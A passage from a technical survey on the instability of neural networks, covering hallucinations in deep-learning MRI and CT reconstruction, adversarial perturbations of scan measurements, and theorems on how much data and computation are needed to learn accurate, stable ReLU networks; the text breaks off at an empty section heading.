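Some scanners let the operator choose a different amount of undersampling for each patient. If extra measurements can make the image worse, as in the third test, a hospital may need a separately trained network for every setting. Antun and colleagues suggest it could need hundreds.

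None of these tests measures how often failures happen. When Antun and colleagues added random noise a quarter as large as the harmful change to the heart scan, the false feature remained. Ordinary noise could therefore cause it, though perhaps with an extremely small probability. They acknowledge that large statistical tests might show that such failures are infrequent.

### What radiologists see and similarity scores miss

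In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, radiologists judged teams' reconstructions of undersampled scans. According to Iagaru and colleagues, even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces an example in which the network added a sulcus, a groove on the brain's surface, that the patient did not have.

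Radiologists' judgements are not fully reliable either. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely six radiologists agreed when they ranked the entries by how well each showed disease. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and six people ranking at random would average about 0.17, agreement was 0.46 for scans with fourfold undersampling and 0.39 for eightfold. It reached 0.78 only in a separate track that tested transfer to other data. The organisers noted that the radiologists agreed more when the entries' structural similarity scores were further apart, which suggests that they agreed mainly when the images were plainly different.

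The other common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It equals 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the brightest possible value divided by the root-mean-square error, in decibels (dB), so higher is better. Mai and colleagues calculate how much it changes when a network erases a lesion. Let f be the lesion's share of the scanned volume, and let r be the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error elsewhere. Compared with a reconstruction whose error is the same everywhere, the overall mean squared error is larger by a factor of 1 + f(r − 1), so the PSNR falls by

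10·log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)).

A stroke of 100 cubic millimetres is nearly 6 mm across and takes up about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if erasing it makes the error there 100 times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by only about 0.03 dB. Erasing a stroke five times as large would lower it by about 0.15 dB. These figures are calculated from an assumed pattern of errors, not measured, but any score that averages over the whole image gives little weight to errors confined to a small region.

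Researchers could still rely on such scores if they had shown that high scores go with correct diagnoses. Mai and colleagues looked for this evidence in 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction. They confirmed that 57 used human readers, but only 18 recorded both a similarity score and a reader's assessment of the same data. None reported how closely the two rankings matched for deep learning reconstructions of the brain. Of the studies of generative methods, 11% used readers, one of the lowest rates for any type of method, although 39% mentioned hallucinations or unstable accuracy. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the labels came from titles, abstracts and index terms.

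One of the reviewed studies comes closer to measuring harm by comparing a two-minute protocol, which used machine learning for reconstruction, with a ten-minute protocol in 66 examinations. Two neuroradiologists who did not know which protocol they were reading agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 cases. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that could have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices (5 mm instead of 4 mm), so the reconstruction may not be the cause. One disagreement in 66 examinations is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from far below 1% to about 8%.

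### A commercial system in the clinic

Iagaru and colleagues quote a study of Deep ResolveBoost, a Siemens system that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. The study compared its brain images with standard ones. An MRI examination usually includes several sequences, which are scans with different contrast settings. The accelerated sequences had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and matched or exceeded the quality of the standard sequences in 95.7%. However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. If these percentages all refer to the same sequences, at least 79% had both good or fair quality and a new artefact.

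An artefact is any feature of an image that doesn't correspond to the patient's anatomy. Most are streaks, bands or ghost images that radiologists learn to recognise, and only some could pass for real structures. Siemens Healthineers, the manufacturer, warns that removing noise can make known artefacts easier to see. At higher acceleration, some artefacts, such as those from pulsing blood, can appear in unexpected places. The 84.8% is therefore not a hallucination rate. The comparison also can't separate the network's effect from that of collecting less data, because the standard scans differed in both respects.

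In two patients, however, some of the new artefacts appeared in the temporal lobes and could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional ones, confirmed that there were no lesions. A radiologist would normally have those other sequences, so an artefact in one sequence would not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis. The quoted results don't include the number of diagnoses that would have changed. The outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clear in the accelerated images.

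A smaller study of Deep Resolve seems more reassuring. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which were accelerated. Only 28 of the pairs showed the brain. The two studies are compatible, because an image can get a good overall rating and still contain a small false feature.

### Comparing images patch by patch

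Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, have developed a method that looks for errors locally. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* describes how it compares a reconstruction with a reference image from a full scan:

1. Cut the same small square, typically 48 or 64 pixels wide, out of both images.
2. Split each square into striped wave patterns and group these by how fine the stripes are.
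3. For each group, calculate how well the two squares match. If a and b list the strengths of the patterns in the two squares, the match is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ* divided by √(Σ|aᵢ|²·Σ|bᵢ|²), where the star denotes the complex conjugate. Identical squares score 1.
4. Going from coarse stripes to fine ones, find where the match drops below a fixed level, such as 0.5 for CT.
5. Flag the square if the drop comes too early, before the stripes reach a chosen fineness.

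The method works with groups of stripes because some mismatch is normal. Even two full scans of the same patient differ in their finest stripes, which are mostly noise. The coarsest stripes usually match even when a structure is false, and hallucinations show up in the stripes between the finest and the coarsest.

The researchers set the cut-off in step 5 using known failures. For CT, they marked false plaques, dents and distortions in five images, with advice from a medical officer, and found where the match dropped in each marked square. They used the latest of these drops as the cut-off, then relaxed it slightly. For MRI, they chose the settings that made the flagged squares overlap best with the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues.

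The two CT networks had to enlarge images that the researchers had shrunk fourfold. They were generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Both had been trained on smooth images from six patients, so only the smooth test images, not the sharper ones, were in-distribution. The MRI test reused a U-Net that Bhadra and colleagues had trained on scans of adults, and some of their scans of children.

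| Task | Method | PSNR (dB) | Structural similarity | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth | Simple interpolation | 33.9 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| CT, smooth | First network | 36.7 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth | Second network | 39.9 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp | First network | 33.7 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| CT, sharp | Second network | 36.1 | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| MRI | Skipped patterns set to zero | 27.7 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
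| MRI | U-Net | 28.2 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI | Total variation | 28.1 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

The networks failed more often on unfamiliar images, but they also failed on familiar ones. The second CT network had better similarity scores than the first on both kinds of image, yet more of its squares were flagged. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, according to the paper. Some errors could matter to a patient. In one image, the first network turned fat into air, and radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

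These percentages evidently include blur as well as false structures, so they are not strict hallucination rates. The method flagged more than a third of the squares in images made by simple interpolation, which only blends neighbouring pixels and can't invent a plaque or a blood vessel. The results also depend on settings such as the cut-off. With the CT settings above, the method flagged nothing in images from a recent network that reconstructs CT scans from only 36 viewing angles. With a stricter cut-off and smaller squares, it flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors there, including an abnormal-looking bowel and false dark bands.

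The samples were also small. All the CT test images came from one patient, as did the five images used to set the cut-off, and the MRI results came from four images. The method did find real errors. The researchers and a medical officer examined the squares it flagged in the MRI scans and found some anomaly in the great majority. It missed some false structures in one slice but caught them in neighbouring slices, so it works better on a stack of images than on a single one.

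Like the hallucination maps, this method needs a full scan, so it can help developers but not a hospital that has only the fast scan. One alternative is to have a generative network produce several reconstructions from the same measurements and treat the places where they differ as doubtful. But Mai and colleagues point out that a network whose prior is strong enough to erase a lesion may erase it in every reconstruction, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

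### Provoking a false detail

Buğday and colleagues tried to make networks insert a chosen detail. They drew a short white line in the middle of a reconstruction and searched for a change to the measurements that would make the network produce that line. The search minimised the sum of two mean squared differences, one between the new output and the target image in the area of the line, and one between the new output and the original output everywhere else. The measurements themselves are very small, and none could change by more than one millionth.

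They attacked two widely used reconstruction networks, a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, on knee and brain scans from fastMRI. To check that the changes were hard to see, they converted the measurements directly into images. The average PSNR between images with and without the change was at least 50 dB, a typical difference of about a 300th of full brightness or less. The networks' outputs differed far more. For the U-Net on brain scans, the average PSNR was 26 dB, a typical difference of a twentieth of full brightness. E2E-VarNet was much less affected on brain scans, at 42 dB.

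The damage often spread well beyond the line. In brain images, some distortions looked like sulci that weren't there, and in knee images the shape of the joint changed.

It is less clear how often the line itself appeared. Buğday and colleagues treat final values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in the quantity they minimised as a sign of success. But if a change of a millionth is only 50 to 60 dB below full brightness, then full brightness is about a thousandth or less. A value of 10⁻⁸ could then still mean a typical error of at least a tenth of full brightness. The example images are better evidence, but they were chosen to show successful attacks.

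They then asked whether a hospital could detect the altered scans without a full scan. They reconstructed each scan a second time with total variation, a method that uses no training data, and measured how far the two results differed. The differences for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely under all three similarity measures, so the check failed even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

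Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone can easily cause such hallucinations. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they searched for each harmful change instead of drawing it at random. With image classifiers, random changes have far less effect than chosen ones of the same size, and this experiment gives no evidence that reconstruction networks are different.

### Are the older methods any safer?

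Antun and colleagues also tested older, sparsity-based methods on the altered scans, and the changes hardly affected them. This comparison favours the older methods because every change was designed to fool a network. A fair comparison needs changes designed to fool each method.

Buğday and colleagues report that two groups compared networks with older methods and reached different conclusions. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring robustness in deep learning based compressive sensing*, found that both were vulnerable to changes tailored to them. Genzel, Macdonald and März, in *Solving inverse problems with deep neural networks – robustness included?*, describe total variation as provably robust and found networks resilient as well. Buğday and colleagues think most of the literature still favours the older methods but see no consensus.

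Theory gives some support to the view that networks aren't special. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, prove a trade-off for every continuous reconstruction method, even when the measurements fully determine the image. Let η be the method's largest error without noise, and suppose that the scanner shrinks the image component it registers most weakly by a factor σ < 1. If every image is possible, then once the noise can exceed

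2ησ/(1 − σ),

some noise adds more error than its own size. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.002, and a more accurate method has an even lower limit. Sparse methods can avoid the trade-off, but not for patients whose images don't fit their assumption.

The older methods also make local errors without any attack. In the FDA researchers' MRI test, the detection method flagged 42 of 196 squares for total variation and 43 for the U-Net. One error it missed was in a total variation image, which lost part of the fornices, two bundles of nerve fibres deep in the brain. Standard image processing can also create false findings. Mai and colleagues cite a conventional filter for one type of MRI scan that produced spots resembling tiny bleeds.

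All this weakens the claim that instability is unique to neural networks. It does less to resolve the concern about invented structures, because one method's errors can be harder to recognise than another's even when both make the same number. Total variation tends to smooth away fine structures, and a radiologist may notice that the image looks too smooth, whereas a false sulcus produced by a network looks like a real one.

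## How many examples would it take to guarantee accuracy everywhere?

When a network makes errors, the usual remedy is more training data. Berner and colleagues asked how much data it would take to rule out large errors, assuming noise-free examples and unlimited computing power. They found that it would take more than 10¹⁶⁰ examples for some fairly small ReLU networks with 15 inputs.

### A spike between the samples

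The proof uses a narrow spike like the one on the unit interval, but in more dimensions. For a single coordinate t, the function

T(t) = M·ReLU(t − a + 1/M) − 2M·ReLU(t − a)

is zero up to a − 1/M, rises to 1 at t = a, and then falls forever. For an input with d coordinates, add one such term per coordinate, subtract d − 1, and apply ReLU again:

S(x) = ReLU(T₁(x₁) + … + T_d(x_d) − (d − 1)).

No term exceeds 1, so the sum is above d − 1 only if every term is positive, meaning every coordinate lies within 1/M of the spike's centre. S is therefore a spike of height 1 inside a cube with sides of length 2/M, and zero everywhere else. A network with 15 inputs needs only 31 hidden neurons to compute S.

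Now suppose that someone wants to recover an unknown network from its values at m points in the unit cube, and that the network may contain a spike of height h and half-width 1/M. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Divide the unit cube into (M/2)^d small cubes with sides 2/M.
2. If m is less than (M/2)^d, at least one small cube has no sample inside it.
3. Take one network with an upward spike in that cube and another with a downward spike. Both equal zero at every sample.
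4. The recovery method gets the same data in both cases, so it gives the same output. At the centre of the cube, the correct values are h and −h, so the output is wrong by at least h for one of the two networks.

Any method therefore needs at least (M/2)^d samples to guarantee an error below h. Ruling out a spike 0.001 wide takes 1,000 samples in one dimension and 10⁴⁵ in 15 dimensions.

Samples leave large gaps in high dimensions. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* measures these gaps by placing a cube with sides ½N^(−1/d) around each of N samples. Together these cubes fill at most a fraction 2^(−d) of the unit cube. With a million samples in 15 dimensions, each cube has sides of about 0.2, and a random point in the unit cube has at most a one in 32,768 chance of falling inside any of them.

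### The bound in numbers

If weights could be arbitrarily large, a spike of height 1 could be arbitrarily narrow, and no number of samples would be enough. Berner and colleagues therefore limit every weight and bias to the range from −c to c. They consider all ReLU networks with d inputs and L layers of width up to 3d, counting the output layer. To guarantee a uniform error of at most ε for every such network, a method needs at least

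m ≥ (c^L·(3d)^(L−2) / (512ε))^d

samples. For ε = 1/1024, this is 2^d·c^(dL)·(3d)^(d(L−2)). With 15 inputs, seven layers of width up to 45 and coefficients up to 2, it comes to 2¹²⁰·45⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁶⁰. The largest of these networks has only about 11,000 parameters.

The bound is so large because each layer can amplify the spike. If all 45 neurons in a layer carry the same signal and every outgoing weight is 2, each neuron in the next layer receives 90 times that signal. In this example, the first two layers can produce a spike of half-width 1/M and height 2/M. The other five layers each multiply the height by 90, bringing it to 2·90⁵/M, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰/M. A spike with a half-width below 10⁻¹³ can therefore reach a height of 1/1024. Counting small cubes as above then gives more than 10¹⁹¹ samples. The published bound is lower because it also covers methods that make random choices.

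Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, using a method that involves no training. It divides the unit cube into equal small cubes, samples the target at the centre of each, and outputs that value throughout that cube. For the networks above, (d·c^L·(3d)^(L−1)/ε)^d samples are enough, or about 10²⁴³ in the example. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is the best possible. But both grow like 1/ε^d, so in 15 dimensions halving the error takes about 32,768 times as many samples, and no training method can improve on that rate.

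The bound depends heavily on the limit on the coefficients. At c = 0.15, which is about the largest starting weight that Berner and colleagues' initialisation rule gives at this width, the bound falls to about 10⁴² samples. At c = 0.05 it falls below ten, which is almost no constraint. Limiting the weights of a whole layer together has a similar effect. If the squares of a layer's weights may add up to at most 4, the bound is about 10¹⁶ for an error of 1/1024 but only about 460 for an error of 0.01. Berner and colleagues note that with such strong limits, the exponential growth appears only at very fine accuracies.

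### Why average error needs far fewer samples

A million samples in 15 dimensions can easily miss a spike of height 1 confined to a cube with sides of 0.2. But missing it adds less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the average error, so anyone who needs only a small average error can ignore the spike.

In statistical learning theory, the number of samples needed depends on the pseudo-dimension D, a measure of how many different patterns of outputs a class of functions can produce. If the functions are bounded, about D/ε² samples are enough for an average squared error of ε. For ReLU networks of a given depth, this number grows only polynomially with the input dimension. The result assumes that training finds the network with the smallest training error.

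For polynomials of known degree, even uniform accuracy takes few samples. In one variable, m exact samples determine a polynomial of degree below m. If two such polynomials agreed at all m points, their difference would have m roots, but a nonzero polynomial of degree below m has fewer. In 15 variables, a polynomial of degree at most 2 has 136 coefficients, and 136 well-chosen samples determine them. A polynomial can't have a spike in one place and be zero everywhere else, so its values in one region constrain its values everywhere else. ReLU networks, by contrast, can change in one small region without changing anywhere else.

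Berner and colleagues describe their result as highly specific to neural networks, but polynomial approximation can have a similar gap. Adcock and colleagues consider smooth functions of infinitely many variables, most of which have little influence. A sum of s well-chosen polynomials approximates each of these functions with an error that shrinks steadily as s grows. But if the influential variables can be anywhere in the list, no method based on finitely many samples has an error that shrinks to zero for all the functions at once, even in root-mean-square error. The gap nearly closes if the variables are, on average, in order of importance. In both cases, the gap arises because the samples don't reveal which features of the function matter.

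### Choosing samples as you go

An adaptive method uses the values it has already collected to choose the next point. It could follow a rise to the top of a spike, but only after one of its points lands on the spike. Suppose the target is zero everywhere. The method then collects only zeros, and its choices produce some fixed list of m points. If the target instead has a spike that misses all these points, the method still collects only zeros, so it chooses the same points and never finds the spike.

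The same trick works for a large class of problems called linear problems. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019), if a deterministic method always takes the measurements that an adaptive method would take for the zero input, its error is at most twice the adaptive method's. *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information* (2024) shows that adaptive methods can gain much more on some linear problems if they also make random choices.

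Randomising the method does not avoid large errors in recovering a ReLU network. Berner and colleagues divide the cube finely enough that any m samples miss at least half of the possible spikes, so a deterministic method has a large error when averaged over all the spikes. A randomised method picks a deterministic method at random, so its average error is just as large. Its expected error must therefore be large on at least one spike.

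Measuring slopes as well as values doesn't help either, because the slope is also zero everywhere outside the spike. This matters in scientific computing, where researchers often train networks to satisfy a differential equation at sample points. An average over a whole region could in principle reveal a spike, and nobody knows whether the bounds still hold for such measurements.

### The gap as a rate of convergence

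*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) had already compared the number of weights a network needs with the number of samples a method needs to find it. The paper considers functions that ReLU networks approximate unusually well, meaning that for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of the function everywhere. If α = 10, doubling the number of weights cuts this error bound by a factor of 1,024.

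We might hope that n samples are enough to determine n weights, so that the error with m samples would also fall like m^(−α). Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that it can't. If the networks have at most ℓ layers and their weights stay below a fixed limit, the best rate for uniform error is m^(−β), up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent, with

β = (1/d)·α / (α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. For α = 10, 15 inputs and seven layers, β is about 0.05. Halving the largest error then takes about 740,000 times as many samples. However large α is, β never exceeds 1/d, and if the number of layers has no limit, it is zero.

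For root-mean-square error, the gap is smaller but still large. In the same example, Grohs and Voigtlaender's results put the best β between 0.45 and 1.27. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner lower the upper limit to 0.55. Ten times as many samples therefore reduce the root-mean-square error by a factor of about three or four at best, whereas ten times as many weights could reduce the error by a factor of ten billion.

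The table gives the best possible values of β as α grows without limit. The last row is for randomised methods that only have to estimate the target's average value over the cube.

| What must be accurate | Limited number of layers | Unlimited number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| The output at every input | 1/d | 0 |
| The output on average (root-mean-square) | 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/d | 1/2 |
| The target's average value | 1 to 2 | 1 |

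Polynomial approximation of smooth functions has no such gap. If the target has smoothness α, the uniform error falls like n^(−α/d) with n coefficients, and some methods achieve the same rate with n samples. The rate therefore keeps improving as the target gets smoother, while for networks the exponent stops improving at 1/d.

The network itself can be stored in a small file. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that the error of the best m-bit description of a function falls at least about as fast as m^(−α). Sampling is a very inefficient way to find this description, because nearly every sample of a function with a hidden spike is zero. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, doesn't remove this gap between the bits needed to describe a function and the samples needed to learn it.

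They conclude that their findings "disqualify deep learning based methods" for problems that need high uniform accuracy, when all we know about the target is that networks can approximate it well. That condition doesn't always hold. An engineer who trains a network to predict airflow, for example, usually also knows the equations that govern it.

### Networks that take whole functions as inputs

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, for example the temperature along a metal rod now to the temperature an hour later. A function has infinitely many values, so a bound of the form 1/d suggests that such networks can't be learned to uniform accuracy at any useful rate. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner prove this for two widely used kinds, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators.

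The L^p norm measures average-type errors. It is the p-th root of the average of |error|^p, so p = 1 gives the average error, p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error, and larger values of p give more weight to the largest errors. For ordinary networks, the best rate in this norm is at most 1/p + 1/d. A neural operator can summarise its input function in d numbers and then apply an ordinary network to them, so the same limit applies to it. Since d can be as large as we like, the limit for neural operators is 1/p. For root-mean-square error, four times as many examples can therefore at best halve the guaranteed error, up to slowly varying factors.

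For uniform error over an infinite-dimensional set of input functions, the best rate is zero, meaning that the error may shrink as the number of examples grows, but more slowly than any power of that number.

A limit of 1/p still allows useful learning on average. *Data Complexity Estimates for Operator Learning* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mhaskar, 2024) shows that for some broad classes of operators, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows exponentially with 1/ε. But if the number of parameters a Fourier neural operator needs to approximate the target grows only like a power of 1/ε, then so does the number of examples needed to learn the target.

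### How much this says about real data

All these theorems concern the worst case. For every method, at least one target in the class needs a huge number of samples, but other targets may need few. Berner and colleagues leave open whether hard targets are typical.

Their experiments give a little evidence on this. They generated 40 target networks with random weights and one input, and another 40 with three inputs, then trained other networks to copy them using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly bigger than the average ones. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average was 0.00024, because the trained network missed spikes in the target that lay between samples. So even random networks have spikes, though these were mild. The experiments used at most three inputs, so they can't show how the required number of samples grows in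 high dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a class of natural images has only about 20 dimensions, so photographs may be easier than the worst case. But if the inputs fill a 20-dimensional unit cube and we know only that the target's slope never exceeds 1, the target could have a spike 0.1 high and 0.2 wide anywhere in the cube. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would then take at least 5²⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁴. That is far more than any collection of labelled photographs contains, so a guarantee would require knowing more about the target than its maximum slope.

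For adversarial examples, we do know that the correct label stays the same within a small box around each training image. The function that gives the correct label therefore has no hidden spikes in those boxes, so the spike argument doesn't apply, and the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that resists changes within them.

The theorems also apply only to certain activation functions. Popular neural operators use smooth relatives of ReLU, and Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner say that nobody has proved a gap for these, even with finitely many inputs. For average error, *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks of six or seven layers with smooth activations can learn targets of any known smoothness at nearly the best possible rate, whereas ReLU networks of fixed depth can't. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner expect the gap for ReLU networks to remain even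 if the targets had limited slopes, but they have not proved it.

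## If a good network exists, can an algorithm find it?

With too few examples, an algorithm can be unable to tell a good network from bad ones, but more data would not remove every obstacle. Bastounis and colleagues prove two theorems about training. The instability theorem shows that for some problems, every perfectly accurate network of a given size is unstable, although a network of another size is both accurate and stable. The computability theorem shows that for some problems, a suitable network exists but no algorithm can reliably compute it, however long it runs.

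### Accurate but unstable

The instability theorem needs only two input coordinates, each between 0 and 1, so it doesn't depend on high dimension. The correct label depends only on the first coordinate. The label is 0 from 1/2 to 1, 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, 0 from 1/4 to 1/3, and so on, in stripes that get narrower towards zero. Each stripe contains one possible data point, and points in narrow stripes come up less often. The second coordinate is 0 for label 0 and a tiny number δ for label 1, so it also identifies the label.

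| Stripe | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/5 | δ | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/5 to 1/4 | 2/9 | δ | 1 |

A network can label all these points correctly by dividing the second coordinate by δ, which takes one neuron per layer. The second coordinate is an extreme case of a fragile feature, because lowering it by δ changes every 1 this network outputs to 0.

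A stable network has to ignore the second coordinate and work out the stripe from the first. This takes a large enough network, because the output of a ReLU network along any straight line consists of straight segments. The N₁ neurons of the first hidden layer can bend it in at most N₁ places, which makes N₁ + 1 segments. Within each segment, every neuron in the next layer can add at most one more bend. A network with L − 1 hidden layers therefore has at most

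(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ··· (N_{L−1} + 1)

segments. Each segment only rises or only falls, so it can switch from one label to the other at most once. If the data cover far more stripes than the network has segments, the network gives wrong answers at some of the points whose second coordinate is 0.

If such a point lies in a stripe with label 0, it is a data point, and the network is inaccurate there. If it lies in a stripe with label 1, the data point is δ away. The network may be right at that data point, but changing the input by δ makes it wrong.

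The full theorem covers infinitely many problems of this kind. Choose a network size, a limit ε on the size of a change, a whole number q, and a probability p. Suppose that the training and validation sets together contain at least

C · max(p⁻³, [q(N₁ + 1) ··· (N_{L−1} + 1)]^1.5)

examples, where C is a fixed constant. Then, with probability above 1 − p, all of the following hold:

1. Some network of the chosen size has zero training loss and also labels every validation example correctly.
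2. For every network of that size, a single change shorter than ε, to at most two coordinates, gives a wrong output on at least q of the examples. Applying a threshold to the output doesn't help.
3. A network of another size labels every example correctly, and still does so after any sufficiently small change.

About two neurons per change of label are enough for the stable network, since two ReLU neurons can make a ramp from one label to the other.

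### How much data the theorem requires

The table applies the condition to networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 100 neurons, with q = 1. The constant C in the proof is about four million.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Examples needed, leaving out C | Examples needed, including C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 20,601 | 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 91,301 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁶ |

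A sharper proof could probably reduce the constant, but the required amount of data would still grow exponentially with depth, while the number of parameters grows only linearly. A ten-layer network with fewer than 100,000 parameters is tiny by current standards, yet no data set will ever be large enough for the theorem to apply to it.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from fixing the architecture, and that the size of a stable network must depend on the data. This is correct for their problems, because any given architecture is too small for some data set. But an engineer normally knows how much data there is before choosing a network, and can choose one that is large enough. The theorem doesn't rule out a stable network in that case, though training may still fail to find it, since gradient descent often leads to fragile solutions.

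"Accurate" here also means correct on every example. A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons can separate about 5,000 stripes using only the first coordinate. About 1.5% of new examples fall in the remaining, narrower stripes, so this network labels more than 98% of examples correctly and is insensitive to the second coordinate. It still fails by the theorem's standard once the data include enough of the narrow stripes. At the thresholds in the table, the theorem guarantees only one unstable example in the whole data set.

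The guaranteed stability is weak too. The stable network tolerates any change of up to (Cn)⁻⁴ in each coordinate, where n is the size of the larger data set divided by p. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this limit is less than 10⁻⁸⁷. However, the network in the proof tolerates any change to the second coordinate, so it resists the attack that defeats the other networks.

### Can adversarial training help?

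Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot cure the instability, and that any stability it adds must reduce accuracy. For their problems, this follows from the second part of the theorem, which covers every network of the chosen size, however it was trained. More training data doesn't help either, and can make things worse by adding stripes.

The conclusion doesn't apply to photographs. Nobody has shown that photographs contain anything like thousands of alternating stripes along a line, and the data sets are far below the theorem's threshold. Crawford and colleagues used adversarial training to make a ResNet-50 far more robust without changing its architecture. Many errors remained, but the instability theorem doesn't explain them.

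A later construction makes the architecture look less important. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) describes a stable and an unstable network of the same size, both with zero loss on the training and test data. The unstable one outputs 1 when each of the n input coordinates lies between −1/√n and 1/√n. These inputs form a cube, and about half of the data lie exactly at its corners. A small random change keeps a corner point inside the cube only if it moves all n coordinates inwards, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With 30 coordinates, all but about one in a billion of these changes fool the network.

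A slightly larger cube removes the problem but doesn't lower the loss. The weights of the two networks can even be arbitrarily close, since dividing all the weights and biases of both networks by 1,000 brings them 1,000 times closer without changing any answer.

Since a stable network of the right size exists here, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could find it, but they warn that checking every small change to each example becomes impractical when n is large.

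Real image classifiers don't behave like the network with data on its boundary. If many photographs lay on the boundary, small random changes would often fool a classifier, but they almost never do.

### Checking the examples at hand

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues also show that checking stability on the available data doesn't guarantee it for future data. For some data distributions, their network withstands small changes on all M examples with probability

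(1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)^M,

yet is unstable on a new example with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k is a whole number set by the distribution. They conclude that engineers would have to check a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

That conclusion holds only for failures that are exponentially rare. With n = 30 and k = 1, the network is unstable on about one new example in two billion, so finding one would take billions of examples. If k is large enough to make the network unstable on one example in 1,000, a sample of about 4,600 will almost certainly include such an example, whatever the dimension, as with the narrow spike on the unit interval. The result therefore matters most for systems that must almost never fail, such as those that make billions of decisions where a single error could kill someone.

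### A network that exists but cannot be computed

If an equation has a solution in whole numbers, a computer can find it by trying all whole numbers in turn. So a proof that a solution exists also shows that an algorithm can find it. This reasoning fails for neural networks because their inputs and weights are real numbers.

The computability theorem uses the striped data again, but the algorithm can no longer read the inputs exactly. It can request any number of their binary digits, but must then stop and answer. Its task is to find a network of a given size whose training loss is close to the minimum and output that network's values at the training points.

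Suppose that the algorithm has read a thousand digits of every second coordinate and found only zeros. There are two possibilities:

- If δ is positive but too small to show up yet, dividing by δ fits the data perfectly. Any network with nearly minimal loss then has outputs close to the labels.
- If δ is zero, the second coordinate contains no information. With enough stripes, every network of the given size is then wrong by at least 1/2 at some training point.

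The correct outputs in these two cases differ by almost 1/2 at some point, so any answer is wrong by almost 1/4 in at least one case. Reading more digits doesn't help, because δ could be smaller still. A randomised algorithm can guess, but it can't guarantee a success probability above 1/2 on all these training sets.

This theorem requires much less data than the instability theorem. Three times the maximum number of segments is enough, which is 303 examples for one hidden layer of 100 neurons and about 3.1 million for three such layers. For ten layers it is 3 × 10²⁰, which is again too many to collect. An algorithm would fail even if it could use a perfect optimiser on every approximate version of the data, so local minima are not the cause.

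The argument works only if δ might be exactly zero. If it is guaranteed to be nonzero, the algorithm can read the digits of δ until it finds one that isn't zero and then choose its weights accordingly. It always succeeds, although nobody can say in advance how many digits it will have to read.

A more basic objection is that a program can read training data exactly, because the numbers in a computer file have finitely many digits. Bastounis and colleagues reply that computers round during calculations. Even 1/3 has no exact binary form, and the rounded result of a calculation is often the exact result for a slightly different input. This is a good reason to study approximate inputs, but it doesn't show that ordinary training data are close enough to a case like δ = 0 for the rounding to matter.

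The use of approximate inputs goes back to the mathematician Steve Smale, who wanted theories of computation to allow for them and for rounding. Smale also compiled a list of 18 problems for the 21st century. According to Thesing and colleagues, Vladimir Arnold had asked for such a list, inspired by Hilbert's problems for the 20th. The last problem on Smale's list is "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Bastounis and colleagues present both of their theorems as contributions to this problem, but the theorems answer only a small part of it. The computability theorem limits what any algorithm can do on one particular mathematical task, and most intelligent behaviour doesn't require solving that task exactly.

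### Some digits but not others

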